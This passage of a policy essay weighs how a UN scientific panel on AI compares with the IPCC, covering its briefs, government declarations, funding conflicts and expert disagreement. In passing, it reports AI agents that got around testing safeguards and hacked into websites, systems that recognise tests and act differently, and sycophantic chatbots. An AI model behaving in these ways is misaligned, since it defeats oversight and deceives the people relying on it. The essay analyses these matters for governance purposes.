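The panel names three conditions for losing control: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio thinks all three were present in the OpenAI incident. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reproduces a passage of the brief that distinguishes the first condition from ordinary error. Developers can reduce errors caused by a lack of knowledge by making a system more competent, but if the system has the wrong goal, greater competence can make matters worse because it will pursue that goal more effectively. A regulator who checked only how often a system made mistakes would miss this second problem.

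The brief also bears on who should be in charge. The panel finds that the problem for governments is moving from AI models to AI agents, and suggests that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security" as well as one for companies. It also points out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Miller described a similar step in the redefinition of climate as one global system. UN diplomats use "collective security" to describe the work of the Security Council, so the UN can more easily claim a problem described this way.

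News reports made the claim stronger. The Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* said the findings meant that AI safety "must no longer" be a matter only for companies. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* presented a brief that made no recommendations as a call for action. The panel was partly responsible, since one of its members said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

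Sense (a) is true only if governments adopt the panel's categories, and so far there is little sign that they have. On the day the brief came out, a group of leaders issued a declaration about "frontier AI models" and "capability thresholds". Both terms were in use before the panel existed, and capability thresholds measure only one of the panel's three conditions. The leaders could hardly have used a brief published that same day, but the panel's July report already had a section on the challenge of agents. In November Guterres was still asking for independent tests of advanced models.

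The clearest use of the panel's work so far is minor. At the COP31 climate summit, the co-chairs of an initiative on reliable climate information quoted the panel's remark that "producing fluent text is easier than producing factual text", according to allAfrica's *New Initiative Targets AI and Reliable Climate Change Information*. Two of the three co-chairs were the UN and its agency UNESCO, so this was mostly one part of the UN quoting another.

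The panel's definition of AI may matter more in the long run, because laws need one. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, expects the definition to influence policy for years and objects that it leaves out the people who build the systems. No government has yet adopted it in a law, so its influence on policy is still a prediction.

### Who speaks at the UN about AI

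Scientists on the panel now have a regular place in the UN's debates. According to a UN transcript, Guterres was to make brief remarks at the launch of the preliminary report and leave the rest to Bengio and Ressa. The annual reports go to the Global Dialogue, which next meets in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly created this modest version of sense (b) by deciding that its debates on AI should start from the panel's work.

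It is less clear that the panel gave influence to anyone who lacked it. Bengio briefed the Security Council in September 2025, months before the Assembly appointed him, and he was already leading the International AI Safety Report. Company executives don't need the panel to be heard either. In the week of the brief, the Security Council heard from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose agents had caused the incident. France has promoted a separate Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of the AI industry had signed by late November, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

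The change may be greater for countries that do not build advanced AI. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never before taken part in a debate on AI. Any government could have attended the dialogue even without a scientific panel, but the panel has given some of these countries' concerns more weight. In November it published a second brief, on what countries need in order to benefit from AI. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, includes the panel's finding that users can get around a system's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

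Three days later a panel member, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, told a UN summit in Barbados that AI models did much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A minister from a small country who complains about this can now cite a UN assessment. Without one, companies might have treated the complaint as a request for a local product.

### The leaders' call of 21 September

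Sense (c) concerns what governments decide. On the day the panel released its first brief, leaders brought together by Finland and Norway issued a joint statement. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories. Two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so they represented 20 countries and the Commission, rather than the 22 countries given in press reports. The countries included Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain, France or India.

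The leaders want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make it possible to verify them, and call states together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Such an institution would have political authority in the full sense, which the panel does not have.

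The leaders' text gives little sign that they were acting on the panel's advice, although the timing suggests it and Guterres welcomed the text and the brief on the same day. The text mentions neither the panel nor the brief. The reasons it gives are that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real systems, and that "leading scientists and executives" are warning about the pace of development. Everything it says about the incidents was already public from the companies' disclosures. The brief almost certainly came too late to affect the text, because 20 governments would normally need more than a day to agree one.

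The preliminary report is a more plausible influence. It had been available since July, officials in Helsinki and Oslo may well have read it, and Bengio is an obvious example of a leading scientist. The phrase "existing international mechanisms" could include the panel. But the leaders could have written the same text without the panel, because company executives were giving similar warnings and the incidents were front-page news. The panel and the leaders were most likely both responding to the same events.

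### Bridgetown

Later events support the same conclusion. On 23 November, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Goldberg asked Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, what had prompted it. Gill named the incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites. He did not credit the panel, although he coordinates its secretariat and had every reason to. He also said that 135 countries had raised AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from nearly 50 the year before. The panel began work during that year, but so much else happened in AI that the increase cannot be attributed to the panel.

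In Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. The summit's closing declaration was a political appeal by the two hosts and made no firm funding commitments. By then, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call (HeadTopics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

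None of this counts heavily against the panel, which was less than nine months old. Climate negotiations began more than five years after the Villach conference. Talks on the framework would offer a better test than the September call, because governments now have both briefs and time to read them. If the framework's text covers agents and whether people can reliably stop them, the panel can reasonably claim to have supplied those categories. If it covers only models and their capabilities, governments will have kept their existing categories.

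Any institution that verifies standards would also need access to the developers. According to the panel's preliminary report, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and organisers expected Chinese experts to attend, but afterwards there was no evidence that either government had committed to the framework.

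## Where the comparison between climate and AI fails

AI differs from climate in several of the ways that mattered to the IPCC's history, so that history is a limited guide to what the UN's AI panel might achieve. Some of these differences weaken an AI panel, but others may strengthen it, because scientists and governments have settled less about AI than they had about climate by 1988, which leaves the panel more to define.

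### What there is to measure

Anyone with the right instruments can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, and a tonne emitted in 1990 is the same quantity as a tonne emitted today, so a treaty can set a target against a base year. AI has no comparable unit. Researchers mostly compare systems on standard tests, or benchmarks, which go out of date quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning on which the best systems scored 36 per cent in 2023 and about 95 per cent by 2026. Once several systems score near the top, the test cannot distinguish the better ones. A 2023 treaty with special rules for any system scoring above 80 per cent would probably cover many ordinary products by now.

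AI tests also fail in ways that thermometers do not. Developers may train a system on text that happens to include the test answers, so a high score can reflect memorisation. Some systems can recognise a test and perform differently in it, so evaluators may not see how they behave in ordinary use.

Climate differs from AI partly because climate science has had longer to develop. Scientists needed decades of modelling and measurement to give governments one global temperature to argue about. Governments could also count physical inputs to AI, such as chips, electricity and computing power, but these don't measure what a system can do.

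The UN panel has already proposed that evaluators judge the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, and not the model alone. This choice of unit affects who has to answer to a regulator. If a hospital supplier builds a diagnostic assistant on another company's model, a regulator who tests only models would examine the developer, while one who tests deployed systems would also examine the supplier and the hospital.

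Critics think such choices are less neutral than the panel's "non-political" mandate implies. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity always involves political assumptions. McNeil studied UN texts since 2019 and found that the UN treats the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable and necessary, and mainly considers how more countries can take part. If McNeil is right, the UN, which created the panel, may also have partly defined what it studies.

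Because it is still unsettled what exactly is to be governed in AI, the panel has more room to shape authority in sense (a), what counts as governable, than the IPCC had when it began. But companies are defining the object of governance at least as fast as the scientists are. Leading developers have set their own risk thresholds, above which they restrict a model's release, and no common test or outside check applies to these thresholds. When 20 governments called for control of frontier AI in September, they also wrote about capability thresholds.

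### Who holds the evidence

A government that distrusts one temperature record can check it against records from other countries' weather services, but much of the evidence about AI exists only inside the companies under assessment. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. They also design most of the methods for testing the safety of their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel concludes that assurance of safety largely depends on the developers' goodwill.

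Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that an assessment limited to peer-reviewed work would exclude the most current information, which companies own. But an assessment that accepts company data has to allow for the commercial and legal reasons a company may have for sharing some results and withholding others.

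The UN panel has this problem too. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the panel warns against developers assessing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. The criticism is fair for company-run tests, but less so for one of the paper's examples, the estimate of how quickly the tasks AI agents can complete are getting longer, because the best-known work on that comes from METR, an independent tester.

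One response is to involve AI companies in the assessments. Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an industry advisory council of large and small firms, and up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The ozone panels went further and did well, partly because companies with rival interests checked each other's claims. AI has some of the same rivalry, since developers compete and a bank that buys an AI system wants to know its faults. But the leading developers may share an interest in avoiding strict rules, whereas ozone companies cooperated because they expected governments to regulate them anyway.

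Governments can also require disclosure. European Union rules will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain incident databases. The panel could not have written its September brief on the OpenAI incident without disclosure.

For now, this difference weakens an AI panel and raises the standing of the companies, since the panel, like everyone else, has to ask them what their systems do. A law giving outside scientists the right to inspect those systems would change who can speak with authority about AI. Legislators would have to pass that law, though the panel could argue for it.

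### The speed of change

An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, as Pouget and colleagues note. A study cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the length of software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that trend continued for five years, the tasks would be about 380 times as long even at the slower rate. The trend may well not last that long, but at these rates the tasks would become three to eight times as long in just the year between two annual reports.

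The UN describes the panel as a scientific body "designed to move with the technology", and the panel tries to do this by publishing an annual report with short briefs in between. This seems to work for sudden events, as the quick brief on the OpenAI incident showed, but the pace is hard on the scientists. The 40 members held more than 60 online meetings and a three-day plenary to produce the first report in three months, and they may not keep that up for a three-year term alongside other jobs.

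More frequent reports do not help much where the research is slow. The panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice, but underperformed on a later test. A study like this takes time to run and publish, and developers have probably replaced the chatbot by the time a report can cite the result. The panel then has to judge whether a finding about an old system applies to a new one. Climate scientists seldom face this problem, because the physical properties of carbon dioxide do not change between IPCC reports.

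Governments can act faster than any panel. In June 2026, according to Tucker and colleagues, an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. Officials imposed and lifted the suspension at their own discretion, without any statutory process. The UN panel had not yet published anything. A standing body can inform a decision like that only if officials already know its categories.

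AI changes so quickly that an AI panel's numbers will probably not have the kind of influence the IPCC's have had. Dutch judges could order a 25 per cent cut in emissions because a range the IPCC published in 2007 was still usable in 2015 and 2019. A judge would hesitate to base an order on a test score that next year's report will replace. The panel's definitions may last longer, because some of them, such as its definition of loss of control, do not depend on any particular model.

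### Who or what causes the harm

The IPCC attributes global warming to human activity. Salvaggio, an AI researcher at Cambridge, holds this up as a model and accuses the UN's AI panel of describing AI as though nobody had built it.

Salvaggio's main evidence is a series of official definitions. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some degree of autonomy. A 2023 revision dropped the references to human-defined objectives and to design. The European Union's 2024 AI Act restored the reference to design. The UN panel's 2026 definition refers to systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither a designer nor an objective. Salvaggio calls the result "the system from nowhere".

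Salvaggio thinks the panel's description of AI matters because countries without their own AI researchers may rely on it alone. For example, the panel's report states that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning they flatter users and agree with them. Salvaggio replies that companies trained the chatbots on people's ratings, which strengthened the tendency, and that executives released them because their business depends on keeping users engaged. An official who accepts the report's description may look for a defect in the software instead of asking what the company rewarded during training and how it makes money.

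Salvaggio is right about the definition, but he exaggerates when he writes that the people responsible are "effectively absent from the report". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", and reports that the later stages of training alone can make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive. It also asks for legal incentives for companies to build safer systems. Salvaggio also complains that the report's chapter on the evidence uses benchmarks without admitting their limits, but the chapter lists those limits near the start.

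The report is more inconsistent than evasive. It names companies when discussing markets and persuasion, but tends to leave them out when describing dangerous behaviour. The omissions continued in September, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its brief on the OpenAI incident and said that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", without saying who had overlooked them. The announcement did blame current training methods, which developers choose.

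The IPCC is also a less demanding model than Salvaggio suggests. Attributing climate change to "human activity" does not identify who is responsible, and in 2014 delegates removed figures from a summary because the figures drew attention to some countries. A panel that traced harms to decisions at named companies would go further than the IPCC's summaries usually do.

Climate scientists took decades to establish that people were causing warming, whereas nobody disputes that people make AI. It is less clear which human choices cause a particular harm. A harmful answer from a chatbot might result from the training data, the rewards used in training, the decision to release the chatbot or the way somebody used it, and the law treats these differently. If a company's design caused the harm, consumer protection and liability law may already cover it. If people come to think of the system as acting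 on its own, they are more likely to want a new kind of authority to control it. A panel that sorts out these causes can therefore influence which institutions take charge, and it has more scope to do so than the IPCC because the field is unsettled. Salvaggio warns that a panel could exercise this influence through careless wording.

### Whether governments should approve the text

Tucker and colleagues wrote in July that it was unclear whether governments filter the findings of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as they filter the IPCC's summaries. The panel is clear, at least about the wording, that its members had "full discretion" over the content.

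Governments do control the report's deadline and scope. The report has to be ready for the Global Dialogue, whatever state the research is in. The General Assembly also barred the panel from covering military uses of AI, so the report does not address autonomous weapons, and the panel treats the military aspects of chemical and biological threats as outside its mandate.

Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN to choose something closer to the IPCC. They accepted that negotiating a text would be slow, but thought it would be valuable in itself because the officials would get to know each other, become readier to act, and carry the conclusions into other talks. They feared that a purely scientific process under the UN, which is close to what the UN went on to adopt, would lose the legitimacy that comes from involving every government and might still produce a diluted account of the risks.

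Supporters of the panel's design can point out that government approval would have given the United States and China a say over every line about the leading general-purpose models, almost all of which American and Chinese companies develop. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, the United States, which opposed the panel's members, might have blocked the summary. The dispute over the AR7 timetable shows how long a few determined delegations can hold up a decision. Pouget and colleagues also report an accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise, and they think the danger is greatest where experts have to say how likely a future scenario is. Much of the argument about AI concerns how likely future scenarios are.

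In practice, approval gives each state less than a veto. The carbon budget survived the objections of three large countries in 2013, but the scientists defending it could rely on well-established physics. AI scientists defending an estimate based on two years of tests would have much weaker evidence, and delegates would probably win more of the arguments.

On balance, the UN seems to have chosen the better design for a new field, though it has a drawback. Governments have no vote on binding limits planned after the AI panel reports, as they did in the ozone talks, so they can praise a report and ignore it. The lack of government approval therefore makes the panel less able to change decisions (sense (c)). It may help in sense (a), because scientists can publish a category that governments would have negotiated out of the text. The International AI Safety Report is a compromise, since governments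 at least comment on its drafts.

### Funders and employers

On 25 September 2026, four days after the UN panel released its first brief, Ahmed reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the panel has assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. No other news organisation appears to have confirmed the specific ties. The acknowledgement is also hard to weigh, because a conflict of interest can be anything from a properly declared grant to a payment that affected a finding.

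Other sources confirm some of the background to the accusation, but they don't show a link to the people who financed OpenAI or Anthropic. In its report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their support. Tucker and colleagues describe the fund as rooted in technology-sector wealth, and complain that the report gives no amounts or conditions for any donor. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN pre umelú inteligenciu*, a Slovak agency report from February, names two members who work for large AI companies, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. According to the UN's *Panel Members* page, some members come from the private sector.

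When UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the candidates months earlier, he said they would all be independent of any government, company or institution. Each member has since promised not to seek or accept instructions from anyone about the work. That promise covers orders from an employer, but not shares, research grants or the hope of a future job, any of which can influence a scientist without anyone giving instructions.

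Tucker and colleagues asked in July for full declarations of members' interests, a permanent committee with power to exclude members from particular discussions, and pooled funding that no single donor could tie to a particular result. They said they had no evidence of capture. They are not hostile to the project, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. They show that existing practice varies widely. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. IPCC authors make confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews.

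The IPCC is not the strictest model for limiting company influence, probably because people have worried more about interference from governments. AI differs from climate because companies employ so many of the people who understand the technology that excluding them all would leave an AI panel less well informed.

Until the UN publishes the members' interests, this difference weakens the panel, especially in sense (b), who has standing to speak. Courts have treated the IPCC's findings as settled partly because governments did not contest them. If a judge relied on the AI panel in the same way, the losing side's lawyers would ask who had paid its members. The UN can fix this more easily than the other problems because disclosure requires neither new science nor a treaty.

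### How far experts agree

Peter Haas thought that experts influence governments only when they largely agree. Climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, and mostly argue about how fast and with what effects. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI.

An event in New York on 21 September showed how widely views on AI risk vary. Jacob Coxon, who used to work at Anthropic, had recently claimed that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by 2030. Members of the UN panel criticised language of this kind at the event, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Barral said that investing in fear was not very helpful, a view that a critic might connect with her employer. But Maria Ressa, a journalist, also rejected the choice between killer robots and no problem at all. Yoshua Bengio distinguished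 what scientists know from what they can "plausibly" extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

Researchers also disagree about more ordinary questions, such as how AI affects jobs and productivity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites American research that found a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect. One forecast is that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output grows tenfold and wages fall sharply. The panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about jobs, economy-wide productivity or how much AI would help someone deliberately start a pandemic.

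The IPCC did not begin with full agreement either. It published its first report before scientists had clearly detected a human influence on global temperature, and its repeated assessments made the state of the evidence easier to follow. This precedent is only partly reassuring for AI. Another decade of temperature measurements could show whether the planet was warming as the models had predicted. More years of data will help measure AI's effects on jobs and productivity, but they may never settle the likelihood of a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

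Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single body should try to speak for the field. Drawing on an expert workshop in July 2024, they argue that the qualities people want from an assessment conflict with each other. Including every country makes the work slower. Covering benefits as well as risks attracts governments that want to develop their own AI industries, but it gives members more to disagree about. Ireland's representative had already objected that the interim International AI Safety Report was "excessively negative".

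One proposal would divide the assessment of AI between two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved. A separate body, led by independent scientists, would assess the risks of the most advanced systems every year. The OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes could host this body. It would share advisers and observers with the UN body, but the two would not merge.

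The two bodies that now exist do not divide the work as proposed. The UN panel is broad, as intended, but it also publishes every year and gives governments no say over the text. The overlap between the two bodies is a more serious problem. Bengio has a leading role in both, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several important points, including the evidence dilemma. Readers may therefore take agreement between the two as independent confirmation, when part of it is one report repeating the other.

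Others want no such body at all. Soon after the Bletchley summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* argued that an "IPCC for AI" would repeat the climate panel's faults. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, says that the IPCC's reports are too pessimistic, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill the author teams with people who share their ideology. It also feared that companies might one day need the new body's approval to sell AI models.

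This is a weak description of the IPCC. Other critics accuse it of the opposite bias, towards optimism, and governments nominate its authors but do not choose them. Matthew Paterson's work on IPCC authors gives more support to the worry about conformity. That worry is more serious for AI than for climate, because an official consensus does more damage if it forms early and turns out to be wrong. Researchers may drop a question that the panel treats as settled, and governments may write the mistake into law.

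The UN panel's first report lends some support to this objection. The General Assembly asked the panel to record disagreements as well as agreement, but the report mostly presents a consensus. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to describe the competing positions and state how strong the evidence is for each, as IPCC authors already do. They also suspect that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk reflects the research interests of prominent members, and they ask the panel to explain how it ranked its subjects.

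Disagreement among scientists gives an AI panel less influence over what governments decide, because a minister who dislikes a finding can easily find a respected scientist who rejects it. But it may give the panel more influence over what governments argue about. If the panel's members said exactly which observations would change their minds about loss of control, researchers would know what to look for and governments would know what to ask companies to report.
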